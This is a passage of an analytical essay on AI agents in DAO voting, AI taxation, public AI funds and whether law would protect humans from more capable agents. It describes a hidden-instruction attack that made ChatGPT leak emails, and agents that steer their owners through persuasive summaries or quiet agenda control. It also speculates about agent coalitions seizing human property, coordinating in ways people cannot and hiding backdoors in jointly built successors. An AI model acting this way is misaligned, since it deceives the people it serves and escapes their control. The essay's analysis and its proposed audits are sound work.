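Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, thinks low turnout is mainly a problem of attention. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* quotes him saying that people who have to decide something every week are excited for a month and then lose interest. In February 2026 he proposed personal agents as a remedy. Each agent would learn its owner's views, vote on routine matters and refer important or uncertain ones back to the owner. He does not want a central AI to take over, and in Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance* he calls the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian.

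*DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that agents in the UOMI Network, a blockchain project, already vote on behalf of token holders according to rules set in advance. Buterin's agents would have more discretion, because they would have to judge what their owners thought about proposals that no preset rule covered.

Capponi and colleagues' study gives an idea of how well an AI might vote. Their system read each proposal, the forum discussion and the history of similar votes, and then chose an option. It matched the final result 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter who had taken part in at least five votes. But most of these votes were one-sided, and the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option received 60% or less, the system matched the result only 54.2% of the time.

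The study used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do better. Greater accuracy would still not settle whether an AI can represent a person, because the study measured the system's agreement with the group. The system also had instructions to maximise the organisation's long-term growth. An agent that votes as its owner wants would sometimes have to vote for the losing side or for lower growth.

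An agent's instructions can also change its vote. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a language model profiles of voters and asked it to vote for them, either as a delegate who follows the voter's views or as a trustee who serves the voter's long-term interests. In some cases, switching between these roles changed the vote cast for the same voter from "yes" to "no". For example, a smoker might oppose a tobacco tax but live longer with one. Whoever writes an agent's default instructions would decide many such cases, since few owners would change them.

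Small errors could also decide close votes if many agents ran on the same model. Suppose 10,000 people vote through their agents, and 5,100 of them oppose a proposal. If the model misclassifies 3% of the opponents as supporters and makes no errors in the other direction, 153 votes change sides and the proposal passes by 5,053 to 4,947. The agents would still vote correctly for at least 97% of the people on each side, and almost nobody would notice a problem with their own agent. Using agents from several developers would make a vote safer, because independent errors would partly cancel out.

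### Whether delegation weakens judgement

Critics of delegated voting worry that people who stop voting will also stop forming opinions. Voters learn about public questions partly by having to decide them, including small ones. A person whose agent handles 195 of the year's 200 votes would face the remaining five with less practice and less knowledge of how the organisation works. The agent's model of its owner's views could also become outdated, because it would have fewer recent opinions to learn from. If it learned from its own votes instead, its predictions might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

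The agent also decides which votes count as routine. A series of small budget changes could close a programme without any single change seeming important enough to refer back to the owner. This is a form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe, and the owner would struggle to detect it because the agent would have followed its instructions each time.

An agent that gets most of 200 proposals right and asks its owner about five is a gain for someone who would have ignored them all, but a loss for someone who used to read 50 of them carefully. An organisation could limit the damage by requiring agents to pass a few randomly chosen votes to their owners without a recommendation. Answering would keep owners in practice, and comparing their answers with the agent's choices would show how often it misjudged them. But people might skip these votes too, and nobody has yet tested Buterin's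 proposal on a large group of voters.

### Competing models and a human jury

In September 2025, Buterin warned against letting a single AI system distribute funds, because applicants would hide instructions in their proposals telling it to give them all the money. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports that he was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch, who showed that a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak its user's private emails. Voting agents that read proposals would face the same kind of attack.

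Buterin prefers an open market in which anyone can enter an AI model and a human jury evaluates the results. *Distilled Human Judgment* invited people to enter models in two such contests, one to allocate money to open-source software for Ethereum and the other to find accounts controlled by bots. It compares the method to grading 1,000 assignments. A teacher grades 100, several models grade all 1,000, and the model that best matches the teacher on those 100 determines the grades for the rest.

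Competition helps because a trick that fools one model may not fool the others, and their developers gain by pointing out a rival's mistakes. The jury's sample has to be random and secret, or developers could prepare for it. Even then, it would miss some attacks. If hidden instructions corrupted a model's scores on 10 of 1,000 applications, a random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 35% of the time. Even if the sample included one, a single bad score in 100 might not make that model lose.

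Sreeram Kannan, who founded the blockchain project EigenLayer, expects developers to solve the problem of hidden instructions fairly soon. His own objection is that the question of how best to spend public money often has no correct answer, even in hindsight. A jury avoids this only by treating its own opinion as the answer. The winning model then extends the jurors' judgement, including any bias, to hundreds of applications they never saw. How the organisers choose jurors is therefore the main political question, as it was with AgentCity's judges.

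### When AI is more persuasive than people

Both uses of personal agents assume that people can form their own wishes, which agents then carry out. But there is evidence that AI can be very good at changing those wishes. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had earlier described in *Import AI 414* a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet outdid humans at leading people to both correct and false answers, so persuasiveness is no sign that an AI is telling the truth.

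In bargaining, a company's AI could talk a customer into a bad deal. A personal agent could protect its owner by passing on only the price and terms, without the sales pitch. But it could also influence its owner, for example by suggesting that $150 is reasonable compensation for a noisy evening when the owner had been thinking of $200. The owner might then be satisfied with a deal that was easy for the agent to make.

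In voting, the risk is greatest when the agent refers a question back to the person it represents. It usually has to summarise the proposal, and a persuasive summary could lead the person to approve whatever the agent would have chosen anyway, while still appearing to be in control. The experiment on group consensus found that people are somewhat reluctant to adopt ideas from a partner they believe is an AI, but they may be less wary of an agent they have trusted for years.

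Auditors could test for this by randomly giving some owners the agent's summary and others the original proposal. If the first group's "yes" vote were ten percentage points higher across many proposals, the summaries would probably be influencing them. An organisation could also show voters arguments from two agents on opposite sides. If all the agents came from one company with an interest in the result, neither method would help much unless someone independent ran the tests. The AISI and Oxford results concern arguments and donations, so they don't show how far a personal agent could shift votes over several years.

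### Counting voters that can be copied

A developer can copy an agent in seconds, so a rule that gave votes to agents would also have to define when a copy becomes a new voter. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, show how much that definition matters in economic life. They simulated a market with eight customers, 16 agents that planned routes, and an exact copy of each agent's planning skill. The customers posted 64 tasks, and only four could run at a time because computing power was scarce.

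Gurney and Morstatter ran the market under three sets of rules. One treated each copy as a new supplier that owned its skill and received its own payments. Another treated it as extra capacity that the original agent licensed out, with temporary programs doing the tasks. The third treated it as a successor that had its own account but shared the original's duties. The computing work was the same each time, including the routes and completion times. The final column below assumes that the eight customers are people and that every participant has a vote, neither of which is part of the simulation.

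| The rules treat a copy as | Participants | Human share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A new supplier | 40 | 20% |
| Licensed capacity | 24 | 33% |
| A successor | 40 | 20% |

The rules for successors suggest another option: an agent and all its copies could share one vote. The agents would then have 16 votes however often their owners copied them. But an owner could train slightly different agents and claim that each was an original. Gurney and Morstatter cite a legal proposal, *How to Count AIs* by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026), that would group copies inside one stable legal body. The number of votes would then depend on who could create these bodies. The simulation doesn't show which rules work best, because every task succeeded and nobody tried to cheat.

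Most organisations will probably count something easier to observe than minds, such as accounts or tokens. Suppose 100 people each have one account and 10 tokens, while an agent has 1,500 tokens and opens 900 accounts.

| Voting rule | People's votes | Agent's votes | How the agent could gain influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per token | 1,000 | 1,500 | Buy more tokens |
| One per account | 100 | 900 | Open more accounts |
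| One per verified human | 100 | 0 | Pay or persuade people |

Voting by token makes influence expensive, but it also turns wealth directly into political power. Attackers need to hold the tokens only briefly. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, in ten of which someone bought enough tokens to gain immediate voting power and empty the treasury. Voting by account gives people a vote regardless of wealth, but a program can open many accounts and vote with each one. Only voting by verified human prevents agents from outvoting people directly.

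### Why quadratic voting needs real identities

Some reformers want votes to reflect how much people care. In quadratic voting, each voter gets a set number of credits, and casting n votes on a question takes n² credits, so two votes take 4 credits and ten take 100. Since each additional vote takes more credits than the last, people have reason to spread their credits across the questions that matter to them. HODL FM's *Vitalik Buterin Ethereum's role in AI interactions* reports that Buterin counts quadratic voting among the ideas that have struggled because of limited human attention. Personal agents could allocate the credits on voters' behalf.

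They could also break the system, because someone with several identities can avoid the rising price. Splitting n votes equally among k identities costs k × (n ÷ k)², or n² ÷ k. For 100 votes, that gives:

| Identities | Votes from each | Total cost in credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

If the organiser gives every identity a free budget, extra identities also bring extra credits. A search for similar voting patterns, like AgentCity's, could miss accounts that vary their behaviour. And 100 real people whose agents all follow one company's recommendation would get the same discount. Quadratic voting therefore depends on voters being independent as well as real.

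### What proof of personhood can prove

A proof-of-personhood system might check a passport, scan an iris, or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers to establish that each account belongs to a different human. It then gives each person a secret credential. When they vote, their device produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. The device also produces a code that is the same each time that person votes in that election. If the code appears twice, the system rejects the second vote. The codes change between elections, so nobody can use them to trace a person's voting history.

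This protects the vote better than it protects registration. Somebody still has to inspect the passport or scan the eye, and a person whose iris data leaks can't get a new iris. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to verify them, to stop collecting data in the country. People without documents may be unable to register, and dissidents may not dare to. If every website asked for the same credential, people could also lose the freedom to keep separate identities, unless the system used a different code for each site.

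Identity checks discourage ordinary members too. Only two of the 48 DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study used them. At Goldfinch, which lets anyone hold tokens but checks identity before a vote, members had registered only 0.43% of the tokens. At Nexus Mutual, which checks identity before anyone can hold tokens, the figure was 72%. This suggests that people may accept a check as a condition of joining but not bother with one later just to vote, though two organisations are too few to establish this.

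Even perfect proof of personhood can't show that the human made the choice. A verified person could sell the credential or let an agent use it, as Buterin's proposal requires. If a vote is worth $5 to a buyer, an agent could offer $5 each to thousands of people, and making the offers would cost almost nothing. A polling booth makes vote buying harder because the buyer can't see how the seller votes, but someone who votes from home could let the buyer install the agent that casts the vote. Encrypted voting systems that let people secretly change their vote could make such purchases unreliable, unless the buyer controls the device.

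An organisation that wanted human decisions would therefore need to control how the vote takes place as well as check who is voting. It could hold its few most important votes in person and let personal agents handle the rest. In-person voting would exclude some people who can't travel, and an agent could still persuade a voter beforehand.

### Whether AI systems should have a vote

Restricting the vote to verified humans excludes AI systems by design, and some philosophers doubt that this will always be right. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom consider AI systems with interests of their own. If such minds could suffer or flourish, a society that ignored them might do wrong on a vast scale. Some might have stronger claims to resources and influence than people do, because they could benefit more from the same resources or exist in far greater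 numbers. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that naively respecting these claims could be disastrous for humanity. They call for new norms and institutions, and for planning which kinds of digital minds to create.

This is a case for some political standing, which need not mean an equal vote. A legislature could appoint a human advocate for AI systems, let them petition or testify, or give them a few seats. There is also a practical argument. A group that has to obey the law but can't influence it has less reason to support it, and agents that own property and pay taxes might come to resemble such a group. But economic rights don't always lead to political ones, as Salib and Goldstein's example of foreign companies shows.

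There are several arguments for letting only humans vote. If AI systems could vote, the owner of a large data centre could copy them until they outnumbered a country's citizens. Developers could also choose what those voters wanted, which parents can't do with children. And nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI system has interests of its own or only describes them convincingly. A country that waited could extend the vote later if the evidence improved, but if it acted too early, AI voters might be able to block any attempt to reverse the decision. If the systems did have interests, though, the delay would harm them.

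Fixed representation would solve the copying problem, but agents could still decide close votes. If agents held 5 seats in a parliament of 100, however many copies existed, they could decide the result by voting together whenever the 95 human members split 48 to 47. An advisory chamber would avoid this because it could raise objections but not pass or block laws. For now, such a chamber fits the evidence better than a vote, because it would let AI systems state a claim without requiring anyone to count the systems.

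## Ownership, taxes and payments that give humans a share

Voting lets people decide how an economy shares its income, but it doesn't itself provide them with one. If human labour earned little, people would need another source of income and something to bargain with besides the threat to stop working.

Three kinds of instrument could give people a share:

| | Who pays | Who decides | Who can end it |
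|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI, paid out in cash | AI companies, and their customers through higher prices | The legislature, in each budget | The legislature, by an ordinary vote |
| Public fund that owns shares | Existing shareholders if the state takes the shares, taxpayers if it buys them | The fund's managers and the legislature | The legislature, by stopping the dividend or selling the shares |
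| Shares or computing time for each person | Whoever funds the first allotment | Each holder | Each holder, by selling, or the state, by taking private property |

### A tax on tokens

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on data centre operators, chip importers, AI companies or employers. One is a tax on tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. These are unrelated to the blockchain tokens that DAOs issue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) explains how such a tax could work and what researchers would have to solve first.

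The tax on AI companies would be a percentage of what they bill for tokens. It would apply only to final consumption, such as a household's use of a chatbot, and not to sales between businesses. Companies with revenue below a set threshold would be exempt.

An AI company would have reason to report fewer tokens than it sold. It could divide the same text into tokens in a different way, secretly run a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while it reasons. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model responsible for checking the count, in three stages:

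1. **Check from outside:** The cloud company compares the AI company's report with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. **Standard charge:** If that fails, the AI company pays tax on the average number of tokens for that type of model and language.
3. **Check from inside:** If there is no reliable average, the AI company has to show independent auditors how the model generated its output.

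Researchers have not yet solved the first two stages, so a tax introduced today would need the third, which raises concerns about trade secrets. The standard charge also leaves room for evasion. If the average task takes 1,000 tokens, a company whose tasks take 3,000 could report 1,000 without raising suspicion. A company that both develops the model and owns the cloud would also be checking itself.

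To deal with evasion across borders, each country would tax the tokens billed to customers there. Greece would tax tokens billed to a customer in Greece even if the model ran in a country with no such tax, so a company could not avoid the tax by moving its servers. But a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines buys no tokens, so it would owe no tax. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Without measures like these, a self-custodied agent that ran its own model would escape the tax too.

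The exemption for businesses would also leave most trade between agents untaxed. If the café's purchasing agent hired another agent to find cheaper milk, the tokens that both used would be business expenses.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a tax on computing operations because more efficient models need fewer operations to produce the same text. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so if greater efficiency halved the price of 1,000 tokens, it would halve the tax too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this but would be highest relative to price for the cheapest models.

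Three members of the US House of Representatives introduced a simpler version in August 2026. Major AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and care rather than cash payments. Greg Casar, one of the sponsors, argues that such a tax works even if employers fire workers before AI companies make a profit (quoted in Common Dreams, *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*).

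### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments in rich countries depend heavily on taxes on wages. If workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of that in tax, the government collects 18% of national income. If their share fell to 10%, the same tax rate would raise only 3%, and even a 100% rate would raise at most 10%. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine in two stages what could replace this revenue.

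In the first stage, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes at this stage, which also tax existing wealth because owners pay them when they spend it. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate c has the same effect as a tax of c ÷ (1 + c) on both wages and the wealth people start with. For example, with a 25% consumption tax, $100 buys goods worth $80 before tax, as if the government had taken 20%.

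A token tax fits this stage if it falls only on final use, so Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses. Taxes on chips or robots would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax economic rents, which are returns above what an owner needs to justify investing, such as income from undeveloped land or a monopoly. A land tax cannot reduce the supply of land, and if agents bid up land prices, as in the earlier wealth example, it could return part of the increase to people.

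In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and use much of it for their own goals. Consumption taxes then reach little of the economy, so the government has to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose that after the AI has spent what it wants, each unit of capital leaves G units, of which the government takes a share τ and the AI reinvests the rest:

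human income = τ × G × capital

next year's capital = (1 − τ) × G × capital

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less to tax later. The best rate depends on how patient people are. If they give next year's well-being β times the weight of this year's, the best rate in the simplest version of the model is 1 − β. With β at 0.96, that is 4% a year. Another plausible assumption about the value of extra consumption raises the rate to about 11%.

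In the wealth example, a 4% tax of this kind would slow the growth of the agents' wealth from 10% to 5.6% a year. After a century, humans would hold 89% of all wealth instead of 12%, even if they spent every payment. The agents would still overtake them, but after about 184 years instead of 70.

However, someone has to be able to collect the tax. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asks why AI systems that people did not control would let people tax them. He is less worried about what happens if humans remain in charge, because most countries already tax capital. He thinks these taxes help people accept the economic system as legitimate, which may matter more than the investment they discourage.

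Weinzierl also doubts that a large basic income would be enough for people who had lost their careers. He would consider using the revenue to subsidise work, including currently unpaid tasks that mean a lot to the people who do them. This is closer to the House bill than to a cash payment. Long (2026), by contrast, in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, considers the threat to the tax base overstated and advises governments not to redesign taxes around it. Korinek and Lockwood accept that the decline of labour is uncertain, since demand for some human work may survive.

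### A public fund that owns half of each company

Korinek and Lockwood also favour public shareholdings, partly because AI's effects are uncertain. If AI stalls, the shares will return little, but people will still earn wages. If AI replaces workers, the shares are likely to pay more just as revenue from wage taxes falls.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, proposed in June 2026, would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund's value would give everyone in the country just over $1,000 a year. That would not replace a wage. At the same payout rate, paying each person $20,000 a year would require a fund of about $136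 trillion.

The fund could also run short of cash. The bill would not require it to sell shares to make payments, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) points out that most AI companies are not yet profitable. (The payment would be annual, despite the title.) Congress would also have to approve the spending, so a later Congress could stop the payments while the fund kept its shares.

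Roll Call (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, though the general idea has support in both parties and in the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds that would hold stakes in AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests the two companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit.

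### How a fund's stake shrinks

A fund can lose most of its stake without selling anything. Suppose it owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares. The company issues 5% more shares each year to investors and employees, and the fund buys none of them. Its stake after t years is 10% ÷ 1.05ᵗ:

| Year | Total shares | Fund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 5 | 1,276 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 1,629 | 6.1% |
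| 20 | 2,653 | 3.8% |

If the company sells the new shares at a fair price, the fund's holding keeps its value at first, because the company has more money. But the fund has a smaller percentage of the votes and any later profits. If the company sells the shares cheaply or gives them away, the fund loses value immediately.

A fund with no money could not use a right to buy a proportion of each new issue. A stronger term would require the company to give the fund free shares whenever it issued shares to anyone else. A fund with a 10% stake would need one free share for every nine issued to others to keep that stake. The U.S. Senate bill contains such a term in its proposed section 5000E(a)(2), which also covers shares that employees receive as pay. The fund in that bill would own half of each company, so it would receive one share for every share issued to anyone else.

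This protection makes raising money expensive for the other owners. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and sells $100 million of new shares to build a data centre. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $1.1 billion:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $500 million | $550 million |
| New investors | – | $100 million |
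| Original private owners | $500 million | $450 million |

The original owners would break even only if the data centre were worth $200 million, twice its cost. With a 10% fund, the break-even value would be about $111 million. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, warns that it would slow innovation, and this is one way it could. Companies could avoid the penalty by borrowing or investing their profits, since the fund would then bear its part of the cost, but young companies often can't do either.

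Owners might instead move the valuable business into a company the fund doesn't own. The sponsors' summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes rules against moving abroad that apply if people in the US still manage the company or most of its shareholders stay the same. A company that kept its AI receipts below $200 million would owe nothing, and a self-custodied agent has no shares to hand over.

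The fund's influence over companies may also conflict with its need for income. Its representatives on company boards would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit. Reason objects that this would undermine the returns the fund is supposed to pay out. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. Voters could have the same conflict of interest. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, which is more sympathetic to the bill, notes that the bill would give taxpayers a stake in the success of companies that displace workers and burn fossil fuels.

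### Shares and computing time for each person

"Universal Basic Capital" would give people their own shares in AI companies instead of a claim on a public fund. Korinek and Lockwood include it among measures to take before labour income falls. A legislature would not have to approve each dividend, and shareholders could decide how to use the money.

But people who needed money quickly might sell their shares, as sellers did in the earlier auction of computing time, and lose the later income. A ban on sales would keep ownership widely spread, but it would also stop people from selling shares to pay for medical treatment. A compromise would let people sell a few years of dividends but not the shares themselves.

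A right to computing time would give people something that agents need. Each person might receive 100 hours a year at a public data centre, which they could use to run a personal agent or rent out. If agents' demand made computing scarce, the hours would rise in value, while a fixed cash payment would not. If chips became abundant, the hours might be worth almost nothing.

A fixed number of hours can become a smaller fraction of the total, just as a block of shares can. If people's hours made up 10% of all computing capacity and capacity grew by 5% a year, they would make up only 3.8% after 20 years. A right to a fixed percentage of capacity would prevent this but would be harder to enforce, because somebody would have to measure capacity that private owners and self-custodied agents might prefer to hide.

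### What oil money has done to political rights

An income from AI might not last if people had no power to defend it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) applies the earlier argument about dependence to such payments. He writes that rich countries built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions, and that elites who no longer needed other people would have no incentive to support a basic income. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe worth preparing for.

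States funded by natural resources offer a partial test, because they can pay their citizens without taxing their work much. Saudi Arabia has long used oil revenue for public jobs, subsidies and free health care, but its citizens do not elect a national legislature. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, the king announced about $130 billion in new spending. In 2020, after oil prices fell, the government tripled its value-added tax to 15% and stopped a cost-of-living allowance, and citizens had no vote on either change.

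Irwin and colleagues also compare AI income to oil income. They claim that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Many citizens of those two countries live comfortably but have little say over their government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil reserves there in 1969. Its sovereign wealth fund invests oil revenue abroad, and the government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year through the ordinary budget. Norwegians receive no individual dividend. Most adults of working age have jobs and pay tax, so the state still depends on their work and taxes.

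Alaska does pay an individual dividend. The U.S. Senate bill gives the amounts as $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the payment. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Politicians can therefore cut the dividend even in a democracy where every voter receives it, although Alaskans, unlike Saudis, can vote those politicians out.

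Researchers disagree about whether oil itself weakens political rights. Michael Ross, a political scientist, studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. He suggested that governments with oil money could tax people lightly, which reduced demands for representation. They could also spend more on patronage and security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that countries with weak institutions might have come to depend more on oil. They followed countries for much longer, in some cases from 1800, and found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make them less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross argued that the harm began only after the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began collecting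 most of the profits.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the danger arises when money goes directly to the government, shares in people's own names would be safer than a state fund. If earlier institutions matter more, a well-run democracy that set up a fund now might end up like Norway. Neither explanation settles Carvalho's question, because Norwegians' work never lost its value. The Gulf states are closer to his case, since they rely heavily on foreign workers, but political rights in most of them were already weak before the oil wealth came.

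### What makes a payment hard to withdraw

Voting shares give people influence over a company as well as income. With exactly half the votes, the Sanders fund could block shareholder decisions but not pass them alone. Seven commissioners would cast those votes and have to publish them at least quarterly. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. But their terms would last five years, so a determined president and Senate could gradually replace them all.

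People who own assets individually can defend their claims in court. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the US Supreme Court held that workers have no accrued property right to Social Security benefits, so Congress can reduce them. But if the government took somebody's shares, the US Constitution would generally require it to pay compensation. Property is still not completely safe. In 2008 Argentina transferred private pension accounts to the state system, and a legislature can also reduce the value of shares by taxing their dividends.

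A constitutional clause can bind a legislature, but Alaska's dividend shows that it has to protect the payment as well as the fund. The clause could require the fund to pay out 5% of its value each year in equal amounts. Payments would then fall automatically if AI companies lost value, so politicians would have less reason to suspend the rule. But the clause would make it hard to give more to people with greater needs, such as those with disabilities.

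Dispersed custody means no single office holds everyone's assets. If people kept their shares at many banks in different places, or controlled the cryptographic keys themselves, one official could not freeze every account at once. Dispersed custody would not force a company to pay dividends, though, and somebody who lost a key might lose the shares permanently.

These features protect people better together. Secure title to shares is worth little if they carry no votes and the company never pays a dividend. Voting power can also become concentrated again, as it did at Curve, if millions of shareholders let one company's personal agents vote for them. Shareholders could limit this by capping the votes any one agent provider may cast.

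### People in countries without AI companies

The Sanders bill justifies public ownership because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but the bill would pay only people in the United States. A country with no large AI companies could not use the same approach, because it would have no such companies to take shares from.

A token tax would give such a country some revenue, because it is charged where the customer is. Irwin and colleagues consider this one of its main advantages. But the sums could be very small. If a country of 20 million people spent $5 per person a year on AI, a 10% tax would raise $10 million a year, or 50 cents per person. The tax could also raise prices for people who can barely afford AI.

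Countries with AI companies might retaliate against token taxes. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, many of which come from American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries introduce token taxes together, since a market as large as the European Union is harder to punish than a single small state.

A poorer country could also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's fund does, but it would need the savings first. A country of 20 million people, for example, would need a $400 billion fund earning 5% a year to pay each person $1,000 a year.

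## Whether such an arrangement can last

Votes, shares and dividends protect people only while those with the power to cancel them choose not to. Over several decades, agents could outnumber people and outperform them at nearly everything. People would then have no leverage from refusing to work and little chance of winning a fight. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people could still be safe if they and the agents lived under the same law.

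### Why agents might protect human property

Hanson compares choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need cheap goods and neighbours who respect their property, but those neighbours don't have to share their values or want their skills. Capable agents would need law to keep the peace with one another, and if the same law covered people, they could live comfortably on a "retirement income" in a very rich economy.

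The argument, which Hanson extended in *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, rests on roughly five premises:

1. There are many agents, and none is stronger than all the others combined.
2. The agents need law to settle their own disputes.
3. The law that protects agents from one another also protects people.
4. A plan to rob people would be costly to organise, because people with ties throughout society would hear of it early and resist.
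5. After one such robbery, every agent would have more reason to fear being next.

Unlike Salib and Goldstein's trade model, Hanson's argument does not require people to have something to sell. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose private and state wealth he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take that wealth and would win any civil war that followed. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because seizing it would destroy trust in property everywhere.

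The earlier wealth example shows how much agents must fear later losses for the argument to hold. After a century, humans held 12% of all wealth. If the agents seized it at no cost and shared it in proportion to what they already had, each would gain only if the seizure added less than 12 percentage points to its chance of later losing everything. If humans held 1%, the limit would be one percentage point. Seizing human wealth would therefore become less worthwhile as the human share shrank, but only if agents believed that one seizure made another more likely.

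### Where a coalition could draw the line

Agents might not believe that robbing people would put their own property at risk. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay largely sympathetic to Hanson, warns that an obvious boundary between people and AI could let a coalition of agents rob people and stop there. Each agent could expect the others to join in, and if no equally clear line divided the agents, none would need to fear being robbed next.

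*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the point more bluntly by noting that when a farmer takes eggs from a hen, his neighbours don't conclude that he will steal from them. It also describes an imaginary city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and predicts that the human residents would soon hold the real power.

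Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, and that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But in 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent into camps, and many lost farms and businesses. This did not scare other Americans out of investing. Assadi argues that the expulsion of the Cherokees in the 1830s harmed the United States by giving other tribes less reason to trust its treaties. Even so, settlers remained confident in their own land titles. These cases suggest that seizing one group's property can damage relations with similar groups without making the group that seizes it fear for its own.

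Assadi's clearest example of a seizure that benefited those who carried it out is Tasmania, where colonists with far better technology met a small, isolated population with no authorities to negotiate with. He expects agents to be most dangerous if they form a separate society that suddenly meets ours, and safer if many kinds of AI develop inside mixed organisations. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* similarly advises against separate laws for people and AI. That advice conflicts with several designs for keeping humans in charge, such as a separate agent currency, human-only service zones and a human-only vote, which would all make the boundary between people and AI clearer.

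Agents might also coordinate in ways that people cannot. Hadfield and Koh describe games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program. A program could cooperate with an identical program and attack any other. Two such programs would cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. With a similar method, agents could agree to rob people and prove to one another that they would rob no one else. The supplement suggests that they might inspect one another's minds or jointly build a successor they all trusted. Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a backdoor in a jointly built system. Better coordination would weaken Hanson's fifth premise even if it were far from perfect.

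The first premise could fail too. Hadfield and Koh point out that slow communication and the need to monitor workers limit the size of human firms, and that AI may remove both limits. A few giant firms could then organise a seizure more easily than millions of small ones. Hanson's argument would therefore depend on competition law as much as on property law.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that people would gain far more from an AI that wanted them to do well than from one that only traded with them. Shared values would also provide some protection if fear of further robberies failed as a deterrent. Hanson's argument is a better reason to want both good law and good values than to neglect values.

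Even if the law held, people could lose influence, as in the wealth example. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a similar economy, in which AI respects human property but captures all the benefits of faster growth. People in this scenario would be much like Hanson's retirees, who have secure property but little say in how their adopted country develops.

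### How competition can remove people

People could lose their role even if nobody takes their property. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a world of many competing digital minds with no single power in charge. He warned that competition could favour efficient minds that lacked play, friendship or even consciousness, if those things did not help them work.

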